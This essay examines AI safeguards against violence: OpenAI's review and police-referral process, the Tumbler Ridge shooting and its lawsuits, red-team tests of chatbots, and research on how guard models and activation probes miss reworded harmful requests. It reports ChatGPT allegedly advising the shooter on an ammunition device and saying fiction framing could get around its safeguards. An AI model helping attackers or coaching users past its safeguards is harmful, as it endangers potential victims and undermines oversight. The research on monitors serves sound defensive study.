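In April 2026, OpenAI described its safeguards against violence, which begin with training. Under this application of safe completion, ChatGPT should refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but still answer neutral questions about history, news or prevention, leaving out operational detail.

Automated detection runs alongside the model and analyses users' behaviour as well as their messages. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files.

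Staff who review a flag can dismiss it, decide that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI bans the account, and the user can appeal. Investigators assess escalated cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

The last step, notifying the police, requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The user does not have to mention a target, a method and a time, because someone planning an attack may never tell a chatbot all three.

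A mistaken refusal wastes a minute of the user's time, a mistaken ban takes away their account, and a mistaken referral to the police may bring armed officers to their door, so each step needs stronger evidence than the one before.

The sequence can work only as well as its reviewers do. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. If the automated tools flagged one in 10,000 weekly users, the group would have to read 90,000 people's conversations a week. At ten minutes per person, that would take about 375 full-time reviewers.

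### The October 2026 changes

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced further limits, to begin rolling out within weeks. The table is based on Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

| Change | Who it covers | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail about past mass attacks and attackers | Everyone | The topic |
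| No practical information about weapons or security systems that someone could misuse | Users OpenAI believes are under 18 | The topic |
| More cautious answers when someone could misuse the information | Everyone | Warning signs in recent chats |
| ChatGPT can end the chat | Everyone | Signs of fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone |
| OpenAI may pause the account | Everyone | Several chats ended for that reason |

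Under the rule on past attacks, ChatGPT treats the historian, the novelist and the fixated user the same way. All three can learn how the shooting affected the victims and what warning signs people missed. ChatGPT won't reconstruct the attack for any of them, explain how the attacker got the weapons, or compare the death toll in detail with other attacks. These limits apply whatever the user's reason for asking, so pasting in the draft chapter doesn't change what the historian can get. On this topic, OpenAI has stopped trying to distinguish between users and instead restricts the content, much as a weapons classifier does.

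The rule probably does little to keep information from attackers, because it covers details that anyone can find elsewhere online. It makes more sense as a way to avoid feeding a fixation. A chatbot that will discuss one killer after another for hours, and rank them on request, gives a fixated person something that a newspaper archive doesn't. Part of the harm would then come from the interaction itself, as with self-harm. However, nobody has published a measurement of how much such conversations contribute to violence.

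The limit on weapons information for teenagers also depends on the topic, and it applies even when the question looks harmless. It is easier to justify than the rule on past attacks because a wrongful block probably does less harm. Few 14-year-olds need practical details about weapons, though some hunt or shoot competitively. OpenAI has to use behaviour and other signals to estimate who is a teenager. An adult mistakenly placed in the teen version can prove their age through Persona, a verification company. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens.

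Ending chats and pausing accounts both depend on how the user behaves, so the novelist is less likely to be stopped. But OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs, and a novelist who spends months writing from a killer's point of view may look fixated. Ending a chat also gives up the chance to calm someone down. OpenAI says teenagers can still use ChatGPT to de-escalate violence and seek support, but that is hard once the chat has ended.

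Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. It is working on a similar alert for pauses.

### What 200 referrals reveal about the base rate

In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the figure has no baseline. OpenAI doesn't say which countries or kinds of threat were involved, how many arrests there were, or how many referrals it made in any earlier quarter.

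With 900 million weekly users, 200 referrals in three months is about one for every 4.5 million users, and a little over two a day. If 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is 1.35 million people every week. OpenAI can therefore have someone investigate each case it might refer to the police, but it could not give every user at risk of suicide the same attention.

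The number of referrals is not the number of dangerous users. Let P be the share of referrals that concern a real danger, and let r be the share of dangerous users whom the whole process finds and refers. Then

dangerous users = 200 × P / r

The published figures are compatible with both 3,600 dangerous users and 40. There would be 3,600, or one in 250,000 weekly users, if nine in ten referrals were justified but the process found only 5% of dangerous users. There would be 40, or about one in 22 million, if only one in ten referrals was justified and the process found half of the dangerous users.

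The count also depends on OpenAI's policy, since a lower threshold for contacting the police would produce more referrals even if users' behavior didn't change. It seems to mix different kinds of danger too. OpenAI links to two examples, the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son and attack police officers, and a cyberstalking case in Florida. Neither is the kind of mass attack that the new rules on past attackers address.

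Better data may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly Community Safety Reports. The company has promised anonymised examples and relevant data, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing figures on bans, ended chats or error rates.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that around two dozen other people were injured.

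Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems that scan for misuse, including possible violence, had detected one of her ChatGPT accounts in June 2025. One of the lawsuits says the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that members of OpenAI's safety team had urged the company to alert the authorities. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, the law firm of the victims' lead attorney, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity. OpenAI says the activity didn't meet its threshold for referral, which is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company added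 that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

The attacker opened a second account and continued to use ChatGPT. OpenAI says it didn't learn of this account until after the shooting, when it contacted the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town because the company had not reported the first account.

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The families of seven victims filed suits in April, and 30 people who had been at the school filed their own in September. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the premier of British Columbia blames OpenAI for the September suits, saying the company walked away from mediation. The province has since sued as well.

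The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, and some also accuse it of aiding and abetting the attack. The September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat to real people and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denies that political or public relations concerns played a role. OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the case concerns the province's laws and institutions (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument doesn't address whether OpenAI was negligent.

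Whichever version of events is right, the automated detection worked. It picked out one user account from hundreds of millions, eight months ahead, and the failure came later. If executives overruled trained investigators, the main problem was who made the decision, but if the investigators themselves found that the case fell short of the threshold, the problem was the threshold.

Requiring a risk to be "imminent" seems especially badly suited to users who become absorbed in violence over many months. A user who threatens to attack a school tomorrow clearly meets the requirement. Someone who changes gradually may not meet it until the last few days before an attack, and may by then have stopped telling the chatbot anything useful. The criteria OpenAI published in April are more flexible about what a user has to reveal, but they still require the risk to be imminent.

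The ban may have made things worse in one respect, because the attacker returned on a new account without the history that OpenAI's staff had read and understood. OpenAI says it tries to detect new accounts from banned users, but it missed this one. A safety summary or a count of earlier flags helps only if the company can link the new account to the banned user.

Her later conversations show why that link mattered. The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026) describes an amended complaint in which the educational assistant's husband alleges that, in the months before the attack, the shooter repeatedly asked ChatGPT for stories in which she carried out shootings, and that ChatGPT wrote them. Taken alone, any of these stories could pass as dark fiction that OpenAI's rules allow. They mean something very different when requested by someone OpenAI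 has already banned over gun violence, but the text of a story doesn't reveal that ban.

Some of the alleged failures could have been detected without the user's history. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) relays reports by *Mother Jones*, based partly on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and advised her on improving it. ChatGPT also reportedly told her that presenting a scenario as fiction could get around its safeguards. If the reports are accurate, the model's trained limits failed on single exchanges, and account-level review would have been needed partly because the model didn't refuse when it should have.

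The case also falls under two sets of rules that conflict. The attacker had discussed her mental health problems with ChatGPT and described herself as a minor, according to the judge in the California lawsuits. *Mother Jones* describes her as suicidal. OpenAI's rule against quitting conversations about mental health would keep a chat like hers open, while the October change could end it. For such a user, a sensible compromise might be to stop discussing the violence, keep talking about the distress, and send the account to a reviewer at once.

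The right decision in June 2025 was less obvious than it can seem. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts looked equally alarming that month but led to no violence. Suppose that 1% of such users would go on to attack, each attack would kill two people, and a police visit would prevent 30% of attacks. One referral would then save 0.006 lives on average, so saving one life would take about 167 referrals, and about 165 of those would be for people who were never going to attack anyone. Many people would accept that trade if the visits were gentle, but far fewer would if some visits ended in an arrest or a shooting.

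### Tests with simulated attackers

Tumbler Ridge is a single case, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a broader test with CNN in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, testers posed as 13-year-old boys and presented ten popular chatbots with 18 scenarios involving school shootings, assassinations and bombings.

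On average, the ten chatbots enabled violence about three-quarters of the time and discouraged it in 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Eight of them helped in more than half of their responses. Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses, according to the security association ASIS International.

These results look much worse than the 95% refusal rate for violent crimes in Li and colleagues' single-prompt tests. The models and the definitions of help differed, so the size of the gap means little. But part of the gap probably exists because an openly criminal request is easier to recognise than a plan that emerges through several ordinary-looking questions. The testers posed as people planning attacks, so the conversations presumably contained signs of intent that most of the chatbots failed to connect or ignored.

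The test's headline rates, at least, include no harmless users for comparison. A chatbot that refused every question about schools, politicians or synagogues would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to a journalist. A better test would ask the same questions in the roles of a student, a novelist and an attacker, and measure how differently the chatbot treated them. The results also predate OpenAI's changes of April and October 2026, which apply some of their strictest limits to users of the age the testers claimed to be.

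Claude's refusals often included a suicide prevention or crisis line. That can seem out of place in a reply about violence, and a harmless user may take it as an accusation. But for a user like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who was suicidal as well as violent, it could be the most useful part of the answer.

### Surveillance, false reports and lost answers

Monitoring accounts for signs of violence means that software analyses everyone's conversations and strangers read some of them. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and requires them to keep what they read confidential, so in practice reviewers will never read most users' conversations. But conversations can also be disclosed outside the review team. On December 3, 2026, the California judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge chat logs, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had objected on several grounds,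 including a US law that protects electronic communications, but the judge found that it had not shown the law applied to ChatGPT.

That ruling concerned a dead killer whose conversations were central to a lawsuit and already partly public, so it doesn't expose ordinary users' chats. But it weakens any promise that chatbot conversations will stay private. People who fear exposure may avoid describing violent thoughts they want help resisting, much as people at risk of suicide may hide their feelings if they expect a police visit.

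Even so, the argument for involving others is stronger for violence than for suicide. A potential victim has no say in the attacker's privacy and no chance to ask for help. Seek Your Sounds quotes one observer of the case on the "fine line" between protecting a person's privacy and protecting other people. A company can protect both better by keeping brief, temporary notes about serious warning signs than by giving reviewers free access to everyone's history.

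Age checks reduce privacy because a company has to study every user's behaviour to find the teenagers. Tech Policy Press questions whether safety and privacy are zero-sum. They partly are when an adult has to verify their age to get an ordinary answer about a weapon, but a system that required proof only when the answer depended on the user's age would reduce privacy less than one that required it from everyone.

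False reports to the police are a more serious danger. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He was accused of discussing his plans with ChatGPT over two months. He was then released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his eight-year-old son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

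OpenAI cites the case as a success, and it may be one. If the plan was real, a child could have died while OpenAI waited for more evidence. But the lawyer's complaint about the missing replies deserves an answer, because a violent message can be a threat, a line in a role play or a reply to a question from the chatbot. Sending both sides of the conversation would take OpenAI little effort and would help the police tell which it was. The company could also track how many of its referrals the police find baseless, to measure the precision of the most drastic action it takes.

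Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to the company making these decisions at all. He told Bond that only people who profit from these safety systems examine them, and he thinks companies should have to report violent threats. A legal duty would remove the suspicion that public relations influenced a decision. It could also lead to many weak reports, since companies would risk a penalty for missing a threat but not for reporting a harmless user. Requiring companies to publish their error rates as well would reduce the temptation to over-report.

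Writers, journalists and researchers lose the most from the rule on past attacks. A reporter checking how an attacker bought a gun, or a researcher comparing attacks to improve prevention, now gets less from ChatGPT than from a search engine. If their loss is small because they can find the facts elsewhere, the rule also does little to stop well-informed attackers, who can find the same facts. The rule would then have to be justified by its effect on fixated users.

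OpenAI could reduce the loss by exempting verified researchers and newsrooms, as Anthropic does with life scientists. Novelists would benefit less, since almost anyone can truthfully claim to be writing a novel. They probably also need an exemption less, because fiction rarely depends on how a real attacker obtained a particular weapon, and the October rule doesn't stop ChatGPT from writing about an invented crime.

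### Different safeguards for planning and depiction

Planning for violence is hard to judge from a single answer because the answer can be harmless in itself. The evidence builds up over days or months from facts about the person, such as a real target, a repeated fixation or an earlier ban. Account-level review suits this harm because it can combine those facts. Few cases reach the last stage of review, so people can judge each one carefully. Users and developers should not be able to switch this review off, because it protects other people.

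The main risk of depicting violence is that someone reads a scene too graphic for them. A reader who asked for a horror story is well placed to decide how much blood they want, and the right level varies with the product. A children's story app and a publisher's editing tool can use the same model with different limits. OpenAI's ready-made teen policies, which include one on graphic violence, give developers a starting point for such limits.

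Blocking violent fiction more aggressively would do little against attackers. A filter that refused every story in which the narrator commits a murder would block a large part of crime fiction, but a fixated user could still spend months asking about real killers. The filter could also hide a warning sign, because a user who can't get such stories from ChatGPT may write them where no reviewer will see them.

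The two kinds of safeguard have to share information. A permissive setting for fiction should govern what the model writes, but reviewers should still be able to see the stories once an account has given other grounds for concern. Fiction is such a weak signal that it should almost never trigger a review on its own. But once someone has named a real school, or OpenAI has banned their previous account for planning gun violence, a series of stories in which they are the killer should count as further evidence.

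Even good account-level review covers only what one company can see. The Tumbler Ridge attacker also used the gaming platform Roblox, which banned the attacker's account after it turned up in a game that encouraged virtual shooting sprees. Posts on other sites showed an interest in mass shooters. To combine these signs, companies would have to share data about people who had committed no crime, most of whom would be as harmless as the novelist.

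Responsibility is also unclear when another company builds an app on the model. The app's developer manages the user accounts, while the model's developer may see requests without knowing which come from the same person. The model can refuse an explicit request for help with an attack, but only the app's developer can track one user over several months. If that developer is a small company, it may have nobody to review flagged activity.

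## One shared defence or a separate one for each harm

A small company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model can rarely afford a weapons classifier, clinical advisers and a team of investigators, so a single guard that covers every harm would suit it well. A large developer can pay for separate defences, but then has more parts to maintain and more handoffs where a case can get lost.

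### One guard with many policies

The simplest argument for a shared defence is that some guard models no longer have their rules fixed in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input along with the text it classifies. A developer can use the same model with separate policies for weapons, self-harm and violence, and can change a rule by editing a document, without the retraining that Anthropic's classifiers need.

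Many guards are less flexible. Only four of the 18 that *TRACE* (2026) evaluated could sort prompts into user-defined categories. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests safeguards for companion chatbots, gave gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 3 its own 13 categories of harm but ran Qwen3Guard with its built-in policy. A narrow built-in policy leaves some harms uncovered. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Google's ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed most of the harms in a dataset with 14 categories.

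Developers also need to vary how strict a guard is, and guards seem to handle this badly. Ding, Li and colleagues tested guards at several levels of strictness in *FlexGuard* and found them substantially inconsistent across levels. A guard that works well at a strict setting for weapons may therefore work poorly at a lenient setting for fiction, even if both policies are clear.

Even a clear policy can't make up for a guard that reads only one message at a time.

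### Gaps between parts

Separate parts of a defence can each work correctly and still fail together. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes this happening on Bluesky, a social network. An outside classifier scored each post for each kind of content, and Bluesky's automated moderator applied fixed rules to the scores. Some harmful posts fell just short of a threshold. Others got near-maximum scores for a kind of content that no rule covered, so the moderator did nothing. The study suggests using models that take the policy itself as input, which would remove the step between score and rule. The complaint in *Raine* alleges a similar gap at OpenAI between a classifier that flagged messages and anyone who could act on the flags.

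But a shared guard can fail for every harm at once. The setting that left Anthropic's contractor chats unprotected affected its biological classifiers. If one guard had covered everything, the same mistake could have removed the protection for suicide and violence too.

### Several harms in the same activations

Defences can also share one model's activations, with a separate probe for each harm. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) proposes such a system, with a risk score for each policy. However, it tested only whether probes could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and only on one model.

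*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained linear probes for many subcategories of harm. The probes' average AUROC was about 0.88, with no significant variation between subcategories. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A few probes did much worse, and the lowest scored 0.37.

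These results leave open whether a model represents each harm separately or has one general sense of harm. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, found some of both. They took 11 categories and paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. Subtracting the average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones gave a vector v for each category. They did the same with prompts from all the categories together, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a general harm direction, g. They then removed the general part from each category's vector:

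category residual = v − (v · g) g

The term (v · g) measures how far v points along the general direction g, so the residual contains only what is specific to the category. The researchers added each residual to a model's activations while it processed harmless instructions, and asked it whether those instructions could cause harm.

The residual for hate, harassment and violence made harmless requests look harmful much more often, while the one for physical harm had a smaller effect. Several others had almost no effect, which suggests that they mainly encode the topic. The ranking of categories was similar in all three models tested (correlations of 0.89 to 0.97). The residuals also made models refuse harmless requests, but this effect varied more between models.

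A probe for general harm would therefore miss part of what the model represents. But the experiment's taxonomy groups self-harm, assault and weapon making under physical harm, so the results don't show whether a model distinguishes a suicidal person from someone building a weapon.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) identified one internal feature linked to virtually every category of harm, including threats of violence, instructions for self-harm and the locations of nuclear facilities. Other features divided harm by what the user wanted done (such as creating or disclosing something), how the request was framed, and the type of content. Those divisions cut across the categories that developers use. A general feature could still serve as a low-compute first screen for all three harms, but a system couldn't use it to choose the response, because a threat and a message from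 a suicidal person might both trigger it.

### Why a high score can mislead

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful prompts. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.975 that caught only 65% of harmful prompts when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones. Even a 1% false-positive rate is about 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's weapons system refuses.

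Probes may also pick up vocabulary instead of meaning. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1* reports that a probe on the activations of an untrained model could separate violent prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. The prompts had been rewritten to remove overlapping words, but some superficial cue evidently remained. A violence probe with a high score may therefore be detecting violent language, which is a poor guide to violent intent.

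*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) tested self-harm probes on two sets of posts. The best probe on one small Google model reached an AUROC of 0.969 on one set and 0.817 on the other. On the harder set, most of the posts that probes missed used figurative language, referred to popular culture, or discussed self-harm in a legal or news context. The figurative posts are the most worrying misses, because people at risk often only hint at what they mean.

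### Detectors with different strengths

*GuardSet-X* (2025) compared 19 guard models and found that they specialised by domain, which gives developers a reason to use more than one. A single guard's performance can also vary by domain. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 reached an AUROC of 0.90 on medical cases but 0.74 on legal ones.

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* compared five classifiers on seven categories, and none was best in all seven. The largest had the highest F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) in three categories, and a model an eighth of its size had the highest in two. Two even smaller models each led in one category, by less than 0.01.

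All five classifiers in the study, whatever their size or design, did badly in the same three categories, with F1 scores between 0.29 and 0.42. The study attributes this more to the definitions of the categories than to the models, which weakens the case for separate detectors. A dedicated classifier for a vague category would reproduce the vagueness. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) gives examples of text that falls on the boundaries of such categories, including disclosures of mental health problems and justifications of violence.

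When a harm category is well defined, specialised training can help without a separate model. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for biological and chemical harm with a separate classifier, using a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates. On a Llama model, the biological probe almost matched the classifier (82.2% against 82.4%), and the chemical probe beat it by about ten percentage points. Each probe covered one field but used activations the shared model had already computed.

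CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues more broadly for separation. It studied reported AI incidents, identified six ways in which deployed systems lead to harm, and concluded that a one-size-fits-all approach will fall short. It warns that safeguards in the model alone could miss harms that arise from how an organisation uses the model. This supports different responses to different harms, but does not settle whether one detector could trigger all of those responses.

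### Missing the same requests

Developers often run several detectors, hoping each will catch what the others miss. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested whether this works on 647 harmful requests, each in three versions with the same aim. The protected model was Google's Gemma 4 31B. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once in eight attempts.

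The study compared seven monitors. Four were guard models that read only the request. Two were probes, and the seventh, Latent Guard, compared the model's activations with those for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The table shows the monitors' recall on the version of the requests that the model answered most often. The last column covers 344 requests that the model refused in one version and answered in another.

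| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

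Every monitor did worse on the requests the model answered, where it was most needed, than on those the model refused. Karne attributes this to the model and the monitors relying on the same surface features of wording to detect harm. The policy-reading guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, came closest to treating the two groups alike, though its ratio was 2.0 on another version of the requests.

Combining monitors helped little. Of the 344 requests, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 44% and WildGuard missed 51%. If those misses were independent, both monitors would miss about 23% of the requests, or 79. The best pair of monitors missed 108 and raised the false-positive rate to 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so adding a second monitor caught only eight more requests.

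Karne tested pairs of monitors, holding each pair to a total false-positive rate of 1%. Flagging a request whenever either monitor did was never better than using the best single monitor, and averaging the two scores was better for only one of the 21 pairs. Running all seven monitors together was worse than using the best one alone.

Recall on answered requests is the right measure when a flag only blocks the answer, because blocking a request the model would refuse anyway gains nothing. It is less suitable for self-harm and violence, where a flag on a refused request can still bring up a helpline banner or alert a reviewer that someone has asked about attacking a school three times this week.

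### What retraining fixed and what it cost

Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Training on all three versions of each harmful request raised recall on answered requests from 24% to 98%, but the guard also began to flag 16% of harmless requests written in a similar style. Adding harmless examples in the same three styles cut this to 1.1% but lowered recall to 89%.

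Other false flags remained. On XSTest's safe questions that contain alarming words, the false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 9.4%, and further training reduced it only to 4.8%. Karne also tried adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, but this barely improved the XSTest result and erased the guard's gains on 24 benchmarks it had not trained on.

A practical argument against using one guard for every harm is that changing how it handles one harm can affect how it handles another. A developer who adds murder stories to the training data to stop the guard from flagging novelists could accidentally make it more tolerant of disguised weapons requests. A shared guard therefore has to be retested on every harm after each change. With separate classifiers, or separate probes on shared activations, the developer could retrain the violence detector and leave the weapons detector alone.

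### How independent a probe can be

A probe reads the activations of the model whose failures it is supposed to catch, so it may fail along with the model. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) examined this with 38 activation-based detectors on 15 models, taking readings at the end of the user's request and just before the model starts to reply.

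Readings taken at the end of the request were largely independent of whether the particular model would refuse. But they performed poorly on reworded requests, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard in every model. Readings taken just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model's own refusals caught 32% at the same false-positive rate. Most of that advantage tracked the model's refusal decision, and some of it came from refusals that the researchers' automatic phrase search had missed.

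Choosing a position therefore means trading independence against accuracy, at least for the general-purpose probes in these tests. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), which had a different purpose, supports the finding about the later position. Activations at the last token before the reply predicted almost perfectly whether a model would refuse, with an AUROC of at least 0.992 on all seven models tested. A probe at that position may learn to predict refusals, in which case it can't catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer.

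### Why Anthropic's combination worked better

Cunningham and colleagues had more success at Anthropic, where the probe's errors and the separate classifier's were more independent of each other. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of that month's research, concludes from their paper and another on probes for Google's Gemini that combining a probe with a separate classifier can cut cost and error rates.

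Specialised training may explain part of the difference. Anthropic trained its detectors on weapons material and tested the probe against red-teamers' attacks, while Karne trained probes on 3,000 general safety prompts. Karne's retraining results also show that training data can greatly change what a guard misses.

The other likely explanation is that Anthropic's system reads the answer as well as the question. A dangerous protocol is usually recognisable in the answer, however the user asked for it. The guards in Karne's study were not shown the answers. *AERIC* (2026) offers some support for monitoring answers. It reads the model's activations as the answer is generated, and it beat the best guards it was compared with by more than three percentage points in AUROC for implicit harm in dialogue.

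The two studies are not a controlled comparison, though, because they used different models, requests and false-positive rates. Karne's requests also left out the most sensitive categories, because the model that rewrote the requests refused to handle them. A fair test would run general and specialised monitors on the same requests, with and without the answer. Until someone does that, the results support Anthropic's design for weapons but don't show which part of it makes the errors more independent.

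If the benefit comes from reading the answer, it may not extend to self-harm and violence, where a harmful answer often contains no dangerous text. For those cases, earlier conversations are a more promising source of independent evidence than a second detector running on the same text.

### Sending each harm to its own module

A modular system combines a shared model with separate parts. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes one with six adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour while they are active. The model drafts an answer, and a router, itself an adapter, identifies which kind of harm, if any, the draft contains. The matching adapter then rewrites the draft. If the router finds no harm, the user gets the original answer.

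Correction adds little delay because the adapters run on the same model and reuse the computation from the first draft. A developer can add or remove an adapter with only minor retraining of the router. Campbell and colleagues report an F1 score above 80% for routing. Their adapters cover violence, profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour and a general "harm" category, so a reply about suicide or nerve agents would have no dedicated adapter.

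*SHARD* (2026) uses a different set of five categories and writes guidelines for each based on the category's name. It includes a classifier that can choose the category for new prompts, but it picks the wrong one for about one prompt in ten (89.6% accuracy).

How much such errors matter depends on what the wrong module does. Let A be the router's accuracy, R the recall of the right module and W the recall of a wrong one. The recall of the whole system is then

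A × R + (1 − A) × W

Suppose the router sends 89.6% of harmful requests to the right module, which catches 95% of them, and the wrong module catches 30% of the rest (the last two figures are invented). The system then catches about 88% of harmful requests, or 85% if the wrong module catches nothing. The rate could be lower against attackers, because they can look for requests that the router sends to the wrong module.

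A developer can avoid this loss by running every detector on every exchange. If three detectors each wrongly flag 0.05% of exchanges, together they wrongly flag at most 0.15%. But the user sees only one reply, so the developer needs a rule for how to respond when two detectors flag the same exchange.

### Requests that fit two categories

Two safeguards can act on the same message if their actions are compatible. For example, a model can respond kindly while leaving out dangerous detail. A developer therefore has to set priorities only for actions that conflict, such as ending a conversation and continuing it.

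Suppose someone spends an hour describing how hopeless they feel, then asks how toxic a substance is. The self-harm safeguard should determine the reply, because the earlier messages suggest why the person is asking. The model should respond to the distress, ask whether the person is safe, and withhold information that would help them hurt themselves. It can still give emergency advice if they may already have been exposed. A chemical weapons classifier should still be able to block mass-casualty content, but it shouldn't determine the rest of the reply. The self-harm safeguard should also take priority when the request looks like a writing task, as with the farewell notes that Transluce found some models still help write.

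*Opir* has a suitable label for this case, since it files requests for lethal means under suicide risk. If a router labelled the request as weapons instead, the person might get a refusal or a weaker model, and might feel accused. If it labelled the request as ordinary chemistry, they might get the information they asked for. The opposite mistake does less damage, because a worried parent who gets the self-harm response still receives advice about what to lock away, along with an unnecessary question about safety.

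When a user says they plan to kill their partner and then themselves, the system needs two safeguards at once. The company should decide, based on the danger to the partner, whether a trained reviewer sees the conversation immediately and whether to contact the police. The user being suicidal shouldn't exempt the case from referral. In the meantime, the model should follow its self-harm training in how it talks to the user. It should keep the conversation open and urge them to contact someone, but refuse to help with the plan.

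A router that can pick only one category does the most harm when a user describes a plan to harm both themselves and a partner. If it picks self-harm, a company that doesn't automatically refer such cases to the police might never assess the threat to the partner. If it picks violence, the system might end the chat and leave a person in crisis without help. The detector should be able to apply both labels, and the threat to another person should trigger the review even if the self-harm score is higher.

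A novelist's request for help with a thriller about a stolen pathogen presents the opposite problem, because most of it is harmless. The trained model should decide how to write the scene, including how frightening or bloody to make it. The weapons classifier should check for usable technical detail and apply the same standard as it would outside fiction, since a protocol works equally well in a character's dialogue. The writer loses little, because the scientist can seem competent without readers being able to copy her work. If the weapon is a rifle, the rules on violence apply instead.

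If a router treated the thriller as ordinary violent fiction and skipped the weapons check, a permissive setting meant for murder scenes could let a dangerous protocol through. If it classified the whole request as weapons-related, the novelist might get a refusal or a scene written by a less capable model. That would be annoying, but a developer should accept many errors like this to avoid one dangerous leak. The weapons check should therefore run on every answer, whichever category the router picks.
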